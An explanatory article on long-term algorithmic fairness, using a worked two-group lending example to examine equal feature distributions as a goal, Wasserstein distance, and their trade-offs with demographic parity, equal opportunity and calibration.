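# Equal feature distributions as a long-term fairness goal, and the trade-off with short-term fairness

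## How do repeated decisions change the people they judge?

Research on algorithmic fairness studies whether automated decisions treat groups of people, such as men and women or members of different races, equitably. Banks, employers and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a benefit. Researchers have proposed many criteria for judging these models, and most compare groups at a single moment, on a fixed set of records. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) calls this static fairness and contrasts it with long-term fairness, which concerns how a system behaves over an extended period. The distinction matters because decisions can change the people they judge. Repaying a loan improves the borrower's credit record and defaulting damages it, so this year's lending decisions affect the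 records of next year's applicants.

One definition of long-term fairness requires that the recorded characteristics of different groups of people, such as their credit scores, end up with the same distribution. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lear and Zhang, 2024) uses a definition of this kind alongside the older aim of fairness in each round of decisions. The two aims can conflict, though most of the evidence on how much they do comes from mathematical models and simulations, usually of lending.

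### One bank and two groups

Suppose a bank receives loan applications from two groups, A and B, with 100 people in each. The bank knows one *feature* of each applicant, their credit score. A feature is a recorded property that the bank uses in its decision. Applicants with higher scores are more likely to repay, and applicants with the same score are equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to. The figures are illustrative.

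| Credit score | Chance of repayment | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.9 | 60 | 20 |
| 650 | 0.7 | 20 | 40 |
| 600 | 0.6 | 20 | 40 |

The average score is 670 in group A and 640 in group B. If the bank lent to everyone, it could expect 80 people in group A and 70 in group B to repay.

A *policy* is a rule that gives each person a probability of approval based on their features and sometimes their group. "Approve everyone with a score of 700 or more" is a policy whose probabilities are all 1 or 0. A bank could also approve everyone at 700 and a random half of those at 650, so that a person at 650 has a probability of 0.5. Both policies are *group-blind*, because they don't use group membership. A group-blind policy can still produce very unequal results. For example, the cut-off at 700 approves 60% of group A and 20% of group B.

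*Demographic parity* requires equal approval rates across groups. The bank can meet this requirement by keeping the cut-off at 700 for group A and lowering it to 650 for group B, so that it approves 60 of 100 applicants in each group. This policy is no longer group-blind. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) point out in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* that separate thresholds may face legal challenges, although some fairness criteria make them practically unavoidable.

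*Equal opportunity* compares approval rates only among qualified people, which in lending means people who would repay. Under the single cut-off at 700, the bank approves 54 of the 80 future repayers in group A (67.5%) and 18 of the 70 in group B (about 26%), so it also misses this criterion by a wide margin. The separate cut-offs raise group B's figure to 46 of 70 (about 66%), slightly below group A's rate, so the bank achieves demographic parity but not quite equal opportunity.

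The difference between the criteria is sharper for a bank with perfect foresight. It would approve only the 80 people in group A and the 70 in group B who will repay. Equal opportunity holds, at 100% in both groups, while demographic parity fails. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, treat this as a significant drawback of demographic parity, because it rules out even a perfect predictor when groups differ in the outcome. A defender of parity can reply that the difference in repayment may be the result of past disadvantage. Neither criterion can settle that dispute, since both are applied to applicants as they are on the day of the decision.

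### What a loan does to a score

*Feedback* is the effect of current decisions on the population that later decisions will apply to. Models of lending usually assume that a repaid loan raises the borrower's score, a default lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. In the running example, a repayment adds 75 points and a default subtracts 150. The bank gains 1 unit of profit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. The loss is larger because a default can cost the bank the sum lent, while a repayment earns only the interest.

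These numbers match one setting of an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. The scores and repayment rates are real data, but the score changes of 75 and 150 points and the four-to-one ratio of loss to profit are modelling choices. The experiment computes what would follow from those choices and does not track borrowers after an actual loan.

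For an applicant who repays with probability p, the two expected values are:

- expected profit: 1 × p − 4 × (1 − p) = 5p − 4
- expected score change: 75 × p − 150 × (1 − p) = 225p − 150

At a repayment chance of 0.9, the bank expects to gain 0.5 units and the borrower 52.5 points, so their interests coincide. At 0.6, the bank expects to lose 1 unit and the borrower 15 points. Their interests conflict at 0.7, where the borrower expects to gain 7.5 points but the bank expects to lose 0.5 units. If the bank cares only about this round's profit, it will refuse the loan.

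The bank expects to lose money on a loan when the chance of repayment is below 0.8, but the borrower's score is expected to rise when that chance is above two thirds. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, call people between these two limits "investment candidates". Group B has twice as many of them as group A. Lending to all 40 in group B would cost the bank 20 units and raise the group's average score by 3 points. About 28 of the 40 would gain 75 points each, and the other 12 would lose 150 each.

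The width of the range depends on how much the bank loses on a default. Liu and colleagues also tried a loss ten times the profit, which raises the break-even repayment probability to about 0.91, so the bank in the example would refuse even its applicants at 700. A bank that lost only 1 unit on a default would break even at 0.5, and it would profit from lending at 0.6 while its borrowers' scores fell on average. Liu and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, because a lender normally risks more than an applicant does, and Jabbari and Wang make the same assumption in their main analysis.

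The bank now applies its profit-maximising cut-off of 700 for one round. In group A, 60 people receive loans. On average, 54 of them repay and rise to 775, and 6 default and fall to 550. In group B, 18 rise and 2 fall. Group A's average rises by 31.5 points to 701.5, and group B's by 10.5 points to 650.5. Both groups are better off, but the difference between their averages has grown from 30 points to 51, even though the bank never used group membership in its decisions.

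If the same people apply again, the same rule approves 54% of group A and 18% of group B. The difference in approval rates has narrowed from 40 percentage points to 36, even though the difference in scores widened in the same round. The bank refuses the same applicants again because their scores have not changed. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) use the same property in a proof in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*. As long as a refusal cannot raise a score, anyone who falls below a fixed threshold stays below it.

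Whether generous lending helps or harms a group in a simulation depends partly on how its designers assume refusals and defaults affect applicants. Liu and colleagues leave a refused applicant's score unchanged, though they concede that a refusal may lower a real credit score by a little compared with a default. A lending simulation in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), with scores from 1 to 10, also leaves refused applicants' scores unchanged. In their experiments on credit data, however, Valdrighi and colleagues keep the 75-point gain for repayment and the 150-point loss for default, and subtract 50 points for a refusal. For the weakest applicants in the example, whose chance of repayment is 0.6, a loan then does less harm than a refusal, because it lowers the score by 15 points on average instead of 50. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) tracks wealth instead, so a repaid loan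 makes the applicant richer and a default leaves the applicant no better off. Under that rule no loan can hurt the person who receives it, so there is no case for refusing someone for their own good.

### Planning over many rounds

Liu and colleagues studied a single round of feedback and showed that common fairness criteria can lower the scores of the group they are supposed to protect. They chose one round because the wider economy might matter more than the bank's decisions over longer periods. Many later researchers follow the process over many rounds, so they need a way to weigh a loss now against a gain later.

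A loan to an applicant with a score of 650 loses the bank 0.5 units on average. But with probability 0.7 the borrower repays and comes back with a score of 725. If everyone at 700 or above repays with probability 0.9, a second loan earns 0.5 units on average, or 0.35 after multiplying by the 0.7 chance that the first loan is repaid. A third loan, made if the second is also repaid, adds another 0.315. Over three rounds, the bank gains 0.165 units on average from an applicant it would refuse if it considered only the first loan.

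A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical model of such a sequence of choices. Its *state* records the situation at each step, here the applicant's group and score. The decision-maker chooses an *action*, to approve or refuse. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, and the model includes the feedback described above through this rule. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. After each step the decision-maker receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well the step went, such as the bank's profit.

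The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over time. A discount factor between 0 and 1 usually shrinks rewards that arrive later. At 0.9, a unit of profit in the next round counts as 0.9 units today, and a unit in the round after that as 0.81. How heavily the lender discounts future profits can decide whether people in the middle range get credit at all. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three loans are still worth making, by a margin of about 0.07 units. At 0.5, all future profits from the applicant together are worth at most 0.35 units, so the bank should refuse.

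*Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods that find a good policy by trial and error. In Hu and colleagues' lending simulation, the bank is the learner and the pool of applicants is its environment. The current policy decides on each applicant, and the simulator determines whether an approved borrower repays. Each repayment shifts a small part of the score distribution for the borrower's group up by one step, each default shifts a small part down, and a refusal changes nothing. After a batch of decisions, the algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and the cycle repeats. Given enough simulated decisions and outcomes, the algorithm can learn a policy without a formula for how decisions change the scores.

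A procedure that maximizes a reward optimizes only what the reward includes. If the reward is profit alone, group differences affect the result only through profit, so anyone who wants a fair policy has to intervene. Researchers classify these interventions by the stage at which they are made.

*Pre-processing* changes the data before the model learns from them. If the bank had approved 60 people in group A and 20 in group B, an analyst could relabel 40 of group B's refusals as approvals and train the model on the corrected data.

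*In-processing* changes the training itself, often by adding a penalty to the objective. The single cut-off at 700 earns the bank 40 units and leaves a difference of 40 percentage points in approval rates, while the separate cut-offs earn 20 units and leave no difference. If the penalty is more than half a unit per percentage point of difference, the separate cut-offs score better. But a policy that refuses 40 of the 60 good applicants in group A scores just as well, because it also earns 20 units and leaves no difference. A penalty on the difference alone therefore can't distinguish raising one group's approval rate from lowering the other's.

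*Post-processing* changes a trained model's outputs without changing the model. The bank could keep its repayment estimates and apply the lower cut-off to group B when it makes the final decision.

These stages are easy to tell apart in a one-off decision, but harder to separate when decisions repeat, because the output of one round becomes training data for the next. Hu and colleagues use this by replacing some of the policy's decisions with fairer ones before the algorithm learns from them, a step they class as pre-processing. They also include an in-processing term in the training objective to address the difference in scores.

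## What does it mean for feature distributions to converge?

Before an algorithm can reduce the difference between two groups' scores, its designers have to decide how to measure that difference and when to count it as gone. Hu, Lear and Zhang define long-term fairness as "equal feature distributions of different groups at a long-term state" of the decision-making system. If x stands for a person's features, the condition is

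P(x | group A) = P(x | group B)

at some late stage. In the bank example, the same share of each group would have to hold each score. At the start, 60% of group A and 20% of group B have a score of 700, so the condition fails.

The condition compares the share of each group at each score, so the groups can differ in size. It doesn't require the scores to be at any particular level, and the two distributions would be equal even if everyone in both groups fell to 600. Hu, Lear and Zhang treat features as indicators of how qualified people are, and equal distributions alone don't guarantee the better outcome they have in mind, a state free of the effects of past disadvantage.

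### Earlier versions of the idea

Hu, Lear and Zhang present their definition as building on two papers from 2018, but neither paper compares whole feature distributions. Liu and colleagues measure the change in one group's mean score over a single round of decisions. They call a rise improvement, no change stagnation and a fall decline. By this measure, one round of the bank's single cut-off at 700 counts as improvement for group B, even though it widened the gap between the groups. Liu and colleagues do mention growing disparity as a harm of wrongly refusing loans, but their main results concern one group's mean.

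*A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2018) models hiring and assumes that ability has the same distribution in both groups from the start. In the model, the groups come to have equal "reputations", meaning the same share of members who have recently produced good results at work. Hu, Lear and Zhang describe this as parity in the feature distribution, but their formula is a difference between two means. When a result is either good or bad, equal means imply equal distributions, because the mean is the share of good results and that share determines the whole distribution. A credit score takes many values, so two groups can have the same mean and very different distributions.

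Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018) define a more closely related concept, "social equality", in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*. They classify each person as qualified or unqualified. A policy achieves social equality if the difference between the groups' shares of qualified people tends to zero over time, whatever the shares were at the start. In their view, people who support affirmative action usually expect it to benefit society in some way, and this kind of equality is plausibly the benefit they expect.

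Researchers also differ on which property should become equal. In the lending models described so far, scores change while the chance of repayment at each score stays the same. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, instead follow the share of qualified people in each group, and call it an "equitable equilibrium" when the two shares settle at the same value. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tier Balancing*, want group membership to be statistically independent of a hidden "tier", such as a person's socio-economic status, rather than of recorded features, because changing the income on someone's record does not change their ability to repay. But nobody can observe the tier directly, so an auditor would have to infer it from data such as repayments.

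### States, rewards and decisions

All these definitions apply to states, meaning the condition of the people the system judges. Many other definitions of long-term fairness apply to what the system gives people. *Return parity*, one of those surveyed by Gohar and colleagues, requires the groups' expected total rewards over time to differ by no more than a set tolerance. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* uses "long-term fairness" for constraints that must hold at every step.

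Even definitions based on decisions can give different results depending on how they combine rounds. Suppose that group A has 10 qualified applicants in the first round and 90 in the second, while group B has 90 and then 10. A bank approves every qualified applicant in the first round and none in the second. Equal opportunity holds in both rounds, since the approval rate among qualified applicants is 100% and then 0% in each group. Over the two rounds, however, the bank has approved 10 of group A's 100 qualified applicants and 90 of group B's 100. The *long-term benefit rate*, another definition in the survey, reflects this difference because it divides total approvals across rounds by the total number of qualified applicants.

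A bank can equalise approval rates at once because it controls its decisions directly, but it can change scores only by lending and waiting for borrowers to repay or default. A requirement on states, such as equal scores, therefore concerns the consequences of decisions, and nobody can check it from one round's approvals. It also permits unequal approval rates in the meantime, if they lead to equal scores later.

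The separate cut-offs of 700 and 650 show that a policy can meet the short-term requirement without meeting the long-term one. They achieve demographic parity immediately, but after that round the average score is 701.5 in group A and 653.5 in group B. The gap has grown from 30 points to 48, which is only a little smaller than under the single cut-off.

A requirement on states can also compare changes rather than final distributions. In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang (2025) propose comparing how much qualification each group gains over the whole process.

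### Measuring the gap between two distributions

Real distributions are seldom exactly equal, so a training algorithm needs a measure of how far apart they are. Hu, Lear and Zhang use the *1-Wasserstein distance*, partly because a small value limits how much approval rates can differ under certain policies. *EquiPy* (2025), a paper on a fairness software package, explains the Wasserstein distance as the minimum cost of transforming one distribution into another. In the 1-Wasserstein version, the cost of moving people is the share who move multiplied by how far they move.

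For a single numerical feature, there is a short way to calculate it. At each score, we find the difference between the two groups' shares at or below that score. We then multiply each difference by the number of points to the next score and add up the results. This works because the difference at a given score is the net share of people who must cross between that score and the next. Here is an example with scores from 1 to 4.

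| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Share of group B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Group A, at or below | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Group B, at or below | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Difference | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

The differences add up to 1.0. Moving 30% of group B from score 1 to score 4 and 10% from score 2 to score 3 would turn its distribution into group A's, and the total movement is 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.0. The gap between the means, 3.0 in group A and 2.0 in group B, is also 1.0.

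Now suppose that half of group A scores 2 and half scores 3, while half of group B scores 1 and half scores 4. The shares at or below each score are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 in group A, and 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 in group B. The differences are 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, so the distance is again 1.0. But both groups have a mean score of 2.5. A lender with a cut-off at 4 would approve nobody in group A and half of group B. With a cut-off at 2, it would approve all of group A and half of group B.

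The gap between the means never exceeds the 1-Wasserstein distance. The two are equal when all the movement goes in one direction, as in the table. In the second case, half of the people in group B who have to move go up and the other half go down, so their movements cancel in the mean.

Both patterns appear in the bank example. At the start, the distance and the gap between the means are both 30 points. After one round with the cut-off at 700, the gap between the means is 51 points, but the distance is 55. Group A received more loans and so had more defaults, which left 6% of its members at 550, compared with 2% of group B. Group A is now ahead at the top of the scale but slightly behind at the bottom.

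Other measures don't depend on how far apart the scores are. In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023) suggest limiting how much the groups can differ in the share of their members at each score. If everyone in group A had 650 points and everyone in group B had 649, the shares would differ by 100 percentage points at both scores. The 1-Wasserstein distance would be one point, which seems a better description of two almost identical groups.

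In practice, the distance is estimated from samples. Hu, Lear and Zhang's lending simulation calculates it from the most recent 300 applicants, about 150 from each group. Samples of that size differ by chance even when the underlying distributions are identical, so a small positive estimate does not prove that there is a real gap. For example, if both groups were spread evenly over four scores, the estimate would still average about 0.13 steps.

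Having several features makes the problem harder, because the method of adding up differences works only for a single feature. Comparing features one at a time can also miss differences in how they combine. Suppose half of group A has both high income and high savings and the other half has neither, while half of group B has only high income and the other half has only high savings. Half of each group has high income and half has high savings, but a lender that requires both would approve half of group A and nobody in group B.

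### Equal means as a simpler target

Jabbari and Wang's condition, *α-fairness*, requires only that the gap between the groups' mean scores after the decisions be at most a chosen number α. Like Hu, Lear and Zhang's condition, it is a condition on states, but it is weaker. A group with scores of 2 and 3 and a group with scores of 1 and 4 satisfy it even when α is zero, because both means are 2.5.

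Comparing group means is mathematically convenient because each loan changes the group's expected mean by a known amount, and the total change is the sum of these amounts. For a single round, standard optimisation software can then find the most profitable policy that keeps the gap in means within α. Jabbari and Wang acknowledge that a mean captures only average outcomes, and they leave closeness of whole distributions to future work. Their theorems about long-term disparities therefore do not establish that feature distributions become equal, even where they show that the gap in means nearly vanishes.

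### The distribution that a policy would produce

Past records show how scores developed under the policies in force at the time. To judge a new policy, the bank needs to know which scores would result if it used that policy from now on. The definition in *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models* (Hu, Wu and Zhang, 2024) therefore uses the 1-Wasserstein distance between the feature distributions that the two groups would have at a chosen time step T if the bank deployed the policy until then.

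The calculation treats the new policy as a *soft intervention*. A causal intervention changes one part of a system and leaves the other mechanisms alone. A hard intervention would fix the decision, for example by approving everyone, while a soft one replaces the decision rule, so the decision still depends on the applicant's features. Hu, Wu and Zhang train a neural network on past records to simulate how features respond to decisions. They then substitute the new policy for the old one and use the network to generate the later features, so errors in the simulation make the measured distance less reliable.

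The causal version also helps explain why equality can be unattainable. Group membership can affect a person's score at time T through the bank's decisions, as when a low score leads to a refusal and the refusal keeps the score low. It can also affect the score in ways that don't involve the bank, such as through unequal access to well-paid work. A new lending policy changes only the effects that pass through the bank, so those effects would have to cancel out the others to make the distributions equal. If outside forces widened the gap by 5 points a round, the bank's decisions would have to narrow it by 5 points a round just to keep it constant. Hu, Wu and Zhang also restrict the use of group membership in decisions, which limits how much the bank can offset outside effects, and they concede that changing the policy may not always be enough.

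Their definition requires a "sufficiently large" T but gives no rule for choosing one. Their experiments use synthetic data and records extended by simulation, with T set to 10 in one setting and 19 in another. Where T is 19, the new policy takes effect only from step 10.

### Equality at a date and equality in the limit

Equalising the distributions usually takes more than one round. If the bank in the example must not lose money overall, the smallest expected gap between the means that it can reach in one round is 18 points. One way is to refuse everyone in group A and lend to the 20 people at 700 in group B and half of the 40 at 650. Tang, Chen and colleagues similarly prove that, under their assumptions, a single round of decisions generally cannot equalise their hidden tier. They therefore define equality after a chosen number of rounds and separately measure whether one round brings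 the groups closer.

Equality at a chosen date may not last. If group A's average stays at 670 while group B's climbs from 640 by 10 points a round, the averages meet after three rounds and group B is ahead after the fourth. Rateike and colleagues rule this out by requiring a *stationary* distribution, one that the next round of decisions leaves unchanged. Equality can also last while scores keep changing. If the groups have the same distribution, and the policy and the transition rule treat them alike, their expected distributions stay equal in every later round.

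Equality in the limit means that the gap eventually falls below any positive number and stays there, though it may never reach zero. A gap of 30 points that halves every round is down to about 1 point after five rounds, but a gap that shrinks by 1% a round takes 69 rounds to halve. Mouzannar and colleagues prove that a policy leads to equality in the limit when each round multiplies the gap by at most some fixed number below 1. If that number is very close to 1, the result has little practical value, because a bank's customers and the economy will change long before the gap becomes small.

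Mouzannar and colleagues use American university degrees to illustrate how long convergence can take. In 1967, 13% of men aged 25 or over held at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 8% of women. By 2015, the figures were 32% for men and 33% for women. This is a rare example from actual records, although many things besides selection policies changed in those decades.

Each group's feature distribution may settle down without the two approaching each other. Mouzannar and colleagues give an example in which a group's share of qualified people can settle at any of three levels, depending on where it starts. Two groups then have nine possible combinations of final levels, and only three of them are equal. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2019) defines an equilibrium as *stable* if a sizeable set of starting points leads to it,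 and as *fully balanced* if the groups have the same share of qualified people. An equilibrium can be stable without being fully balanced, so a gap between the groups can be as robust as equality.

Rateike and colleagues restrict the policy so that a group's final distribution does not depend on its starting one. It must be possible to get from any score to any other in some number of rounds, and scores must not be locked into a regular cycle. If these conditions hold and the transition rule never changes, each group approaches a single final distribution. The designer has to add a further constraint to make the distributions equal across groups. In one of the paper's simulations, which used real credit data in four score bands and assumed score changes, ten random starting distributions led to the same final one. The policy tested aimed at high profit and equal opportunity, so the result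 is evidence that scores settle, but not that they become equal across groups.

A gap can also shrink without closing. Jabbari and Wang prove that, with high probability, a lending policy reduces the gap between the means by at least a set amount. If the gap starts at 30 points and the guaranteed reduction is 5, the final gap could still be almost 25. Their proof that the gap falls below any chosen size applies only to a different setting, in which a person's score changes after the results of many loans instead of one. In the model from *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (Williams and Kolter, 2019), groups that the lender misjudges to different degrees never become equal except in trivial cases, such as when the lender refuses everyone and both groups' means fall to zero.

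A simulation may end too early to distinguish these outcomes. Hu, Lear and Zhang report that the distance between the groups' credit scores keeps falling throughout the test of their lending policy. This could happen whether the distance eventually reaches zero or levels off above it.

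## Do equal features guarantee fair decisions?

If the distance between two groups' scores levels off just above zero, their feature distributions are nearly equal. Hu, Lear and Zhang justify their target by proving that, under certain conditions, nearly equal distributions lead to nearly equal approval rates, both overall and among qualified people. They expect this to make it easier for a bank to satisfy several short-term criteria at once. Hu, Wu and Zhang restate the result for their causal version of the distance.

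### The bound on approval rates

Let h(x) be the probability that a policy approves a person with feature x. Suppose that this probability changes by at most L per unit of the feature:

|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L × |x − x′|

Mathematicians call such a function *Lipschitz continuous* and L its Lipschitz constant. If L is 0.005 per point, the approval probabilities of two applicants who are 10 points apart differ by at most 5 percentage points. With d for the 1-Wasserstein distance between the groups, the proposition begins with

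difference in approval rates ≤ L × d.

The proof uses *Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality*, a theorem that gives another way to calculate the distance. Any function that changes by at most 1 per unit of the feature has an average in group A and an average in group B. The distance d is the largest difference between these two averages that any such function can produce. The bound follows in three steps.

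1. A group's approval rate is the average of h(x) over its members.
2. Dividing h by L gives a function that changes by at most 1 per unit, so by duality its two group averages differ by at most d.
3. Multiplying by L again, the averages of h differ by at most L × d.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) contains an earlier form of this bound and mentions a proof without duality. The proof matches members of group A with members of group B to minimize the average distance within pairs, and this minimum is d. The approval probabilities of two people m units apart differ by at most L × m, so averaging over all pairs gives the bound L × d. In that paper, the limit on h is itself a fairness requirement, because it makes a policy treat similar people similarly.

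No smaller bound holds for every policy. In the earlier example with scores from 1 to 4, group A's shares were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, group B's were the reverse, and the distance was 1. A policy with approval probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 has an L of 0.2. It approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B, a difference of 0.2, which is exactly L × d. The difference can also be much smaller than the bound. When group A scores 2 or 3 and group B scores 1 or 4, as in the other earlier example, the distance is also 1, but the same policy approves 40% of each group.

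### The bound for qualified applicants

The proposition also covers equal opportunity. Let g(x) be the probability that a person with feature x is qualified, and suppose that it changes by at most M per unit. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who are qualified. Hu, Lear and Zhang assume that both groups have the same base rate p, and prove that

difference in approval rates among the qualified ≤ (L + M) × d / p.

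The policy uses only x, so the share of a group that is both qualified and approved is the average of h(x) × g(x). Dividing this by p, the share that is qualified, gives the approval rate among the qualified. Neither h nor g exceeds 1, so their product changes by at most L + M per unit of change in x. The product's averages in the two groups therefore differ by at most (L + M) × d.

Base rates are seldom equal while the feature distributions still differ. In the bank example, they are 80% and 70%. But the proof does not require equal base rates. Let q be group B's approval rate among the qualified, and replace h × g with (h − q) × g, which also changes by at most L + M per unit. Its average in group B is zero. Its average in group A is group A's base rate times the difference in approval rates among the qualified. The same bound follows, with group A's base rate as p, whatever the base rate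 in group B. The proof does require g to be the same function in both groups, so that a given score means the same chance of repayment.

### Steep policies and hard cut-offs

How much the bound promises depends on L. A common smooth policy is the logistic curve,

h(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))),

where m is the score at which half of applicants get a loan and k sets the steepness. Its slope is k × h × (1 − h), which is largest when h is 0.5, so L is k/4.

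The table applies the bound to the bank's two groups, which start 30 points apart, with m at 650.

| Steepness k | L per point | Bound on the difference | Actual difference | Distance needed for a 5-point bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 15 percentage points | 14 | 10 points |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 75 percentage points | 30 | 2 points |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 150 percentage points | 30 | 1 point |

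The bound in the last row is useless because no difference can exceed 100 percentage points. The equal opportunity bound is even looser. For the gentlest policy, it allows a difference of 34 percentage points among future repayers, while the actual difference is 14.

With a hard cut-off, the probability of approval jumps from 0 to 1, so no finite Lipschitz constant L exists on a continuous scale. Suppose everyone in group A has a score of 600 and everyone in group B has 599. The distributions are one point apart, but a cut-off at 600 approves all of group A and nobody in group B. If scores come only in whole points, L is 1 per point, and the bound allows a difference of 100 percentage points in approval rates.

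The problem is smaller when scores are coarse. Scores in Hu, Lear and Zhang's lending simulation are whole numbers from 1 upwards, so if the distance between the groups' score distributions is 0.1 steps, their approval rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points, even under a cut-off rule. If the distributions are exactly equal, a shared cut-off approves the same share of each group.

Hard cut-offs matter because they are often the most profitable policies. The bank's best policy for a single round was a cut-off at 700. The firm's best policy is also a cut-off in the hiring model from *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (Somerstep, Ritov and Sun, 2024). Hu, Lear and Zhang's training method limits how far the policy can move in one update, but not how steeply approval can rise with the score. A gentle slope can also be much less profitable. With k at 0.02, the bank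 earns at most about 5 units in the first round, whatever midpoint it chooses, compared with 40 from the cut-off, because it refuses too many applicants at 700 and lends to too many at 600.

### Policies that use group membership

The proof applies one function h to both groups, so it covers only group-blind policies. Suppose both groups had group A's original scores, and the bank set cut-offs of 700 for group A and 650 for group B. The distance would be zero, but the bank would approve 60% of group A and 80% of group B.

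Hu, Wu and Zhang state this restriction. But in both papers the trained policy can use group membership, so the proposition may not cover the policy that brings the distributions together.

A short calculation extends the bound to these policies. If the bank applied group A's rule to everyone, approval rates would differ by at most L × d, where L is the steepness of that rule. Giving group B its own rule changes its approval rate by the average difference between the two rules among its members. Hu, Wu and Zhang call this quantity *direct discrimination* and penalise it during training. Under their method, approval rates therefore differ by at most L × d plus whatever direct discrimination remains.

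A bank could instead use a group-aware policy until the distributions match and then switch to a group-blind one. But the gap reopens if the groups respond to loans differently or outside forces push them apart. Somerstep and colleagues warn of a cycle in which one policy equalises the groups and a second, which treats them equally, makes them unequal again.

### When the same feature means different things

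*Fairness Through Awareness* describes a case in which one group steers its most talented students towards engineering and its less talented students towards finance, while the other group does the opposite. An employer that ignores this and recruits from only one field will choose the less talented students from one of the groups.

Suppose half of each group studies engineering and half studies finance. In group A, 90% of the engineers and 50% of the finance students are qualified, and in group B the percentages are reversed. The feature distributions are identical, and 70% of each group is qualified overall. An employer that hires every engineer and no finance students achieves demographic parity, because it hires half of each group. But it hires 64% of the qualified people in group A and 36% of those in group B. Without using group membership, the employer can close this gap only by hiring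 from both fields at the same rate, so field of study no longer helps it choose whom to hire.

A milder version of this problem could arise in lending if a policy raised one group's recorded scores without improving its members' ability to repay. This concern is why Tang and colleagues focus on a hidden tier. Equal score distributions would not reveal the problem, so the bank would have to compare repayment between the groups at each score.

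### Why equal base rates matter

If the feature distributions are exactly equal and people with the same score are equally likely to repay in both groups, the base rates are equal too. Any group-blind policy then produces the same mix of decisions and outcomes in each group. Both groups have the same approval rate overall (demographic parity), among qualified people, and among unqualified people, and their approved borrowers repay at the same rate. When base rates differ, some of these criteria conflict.

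*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves one such conflict. Suppose a model gives each applicant an estimated chance of repayment. *Calibration* requires the estimates to be right on average in each group, so that 70% of the people with an estimate of 0.7 repay. Two further conditions require future repayers to have the same average estimate, u, in both groups, and future defaulters to have the same average estimate, v. By calibration, a group's average estimate equals its base rate. For the bank's two groups this gives

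- 0.8u + 0.2v = 0.8
- 0.7u + 0.3v = 0.7

The only solution is u = 1 and v = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and many other solutions would exist.

Demographic parity conflicts with *equalised odds*, which requires the groups to have equal approval rates among qualified applicants and also among unqualified ones. Shah proves this briefly in lecture slides for a University of Toronto course. Suppose the bank approves 75% of future repayers and 25% of future defaulters in each group. Its overall approval rates are then 65% in group A and 60% in group B. In general, this difference equals the gap in base rates (here 0.1) multiplied by the gap between the approval rates for repayers and defaulters (here 0.5). While base rates differ, the bank could remove the difference only by approving repayers and defaulters equally often, which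 would make its decisions no better than a lottery at picking out repayers.

The same formula shows that the conflict weakens gradually as base rates approach each other. *FACT* (Kim, Chen and Talwalkar, 2020) reports a similar result for several fairness criteria. On synthetic data with a small gap in base rates, the criteria became incompatible only when very little deviation from perfect fairness was allowed. Narrowing the gap therefore helps even if it never closes.

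However, Hu, Wu and Zhang overstate the result when they cite Kim and colleagues as showing that demographic parity and equal opportunity are compatible only if base rates are equal. The relevant results in *FACT* also require calibration. Without it, the bank can satisfy both criteria despite base rates of 80% and 70%. In group B, it lends to everyone at 650 or above. In group A, it refuses 7 of the 60 applicants at 700 and lends to 7 at 650 instead. It then approves 60% of each group and about 66% of the future repayers in each. The policy is odd, because it refuses stronger applicants and accepts weaker ones, but it is enough to disprove the claim. Equal base rates are needed for larger sets of criteria, such as these two plus calibration.

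*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) equalises base rates by altering the data. This resolves the conflict in the adjusted records but does not in itself change how many people repay. Lear and Zhang's alternative target, equal average gains in qualification, would not necessarily equalise base rates. If both groups gained 20 points, the original 30-point gap would remain.

### Changing behaviour instead of features

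Somerstep and colleagues aim for equal base rates directly. In their model, a firm chooses a hiring policy, and workers respond by deciding how much to invest in their skills. They seek a policy that eventually gives the groups the same share of productive workers, the same hiring rate and the same error rates.

In the simplest version, each worker has one skill and the firm sets one threshold per group. The groups differ either in their initial skill or in the cost of improving it. Somerstep and colleagues prove that no group-blind policy can make the groups equally productive, and that only a group-blind policy can equalise the error rates, so the firm cannot do both. This is also a problem for Hu, Lear and Zhang's argument, because in this model the policies their proposition covers cannot bring about the equality it needs.

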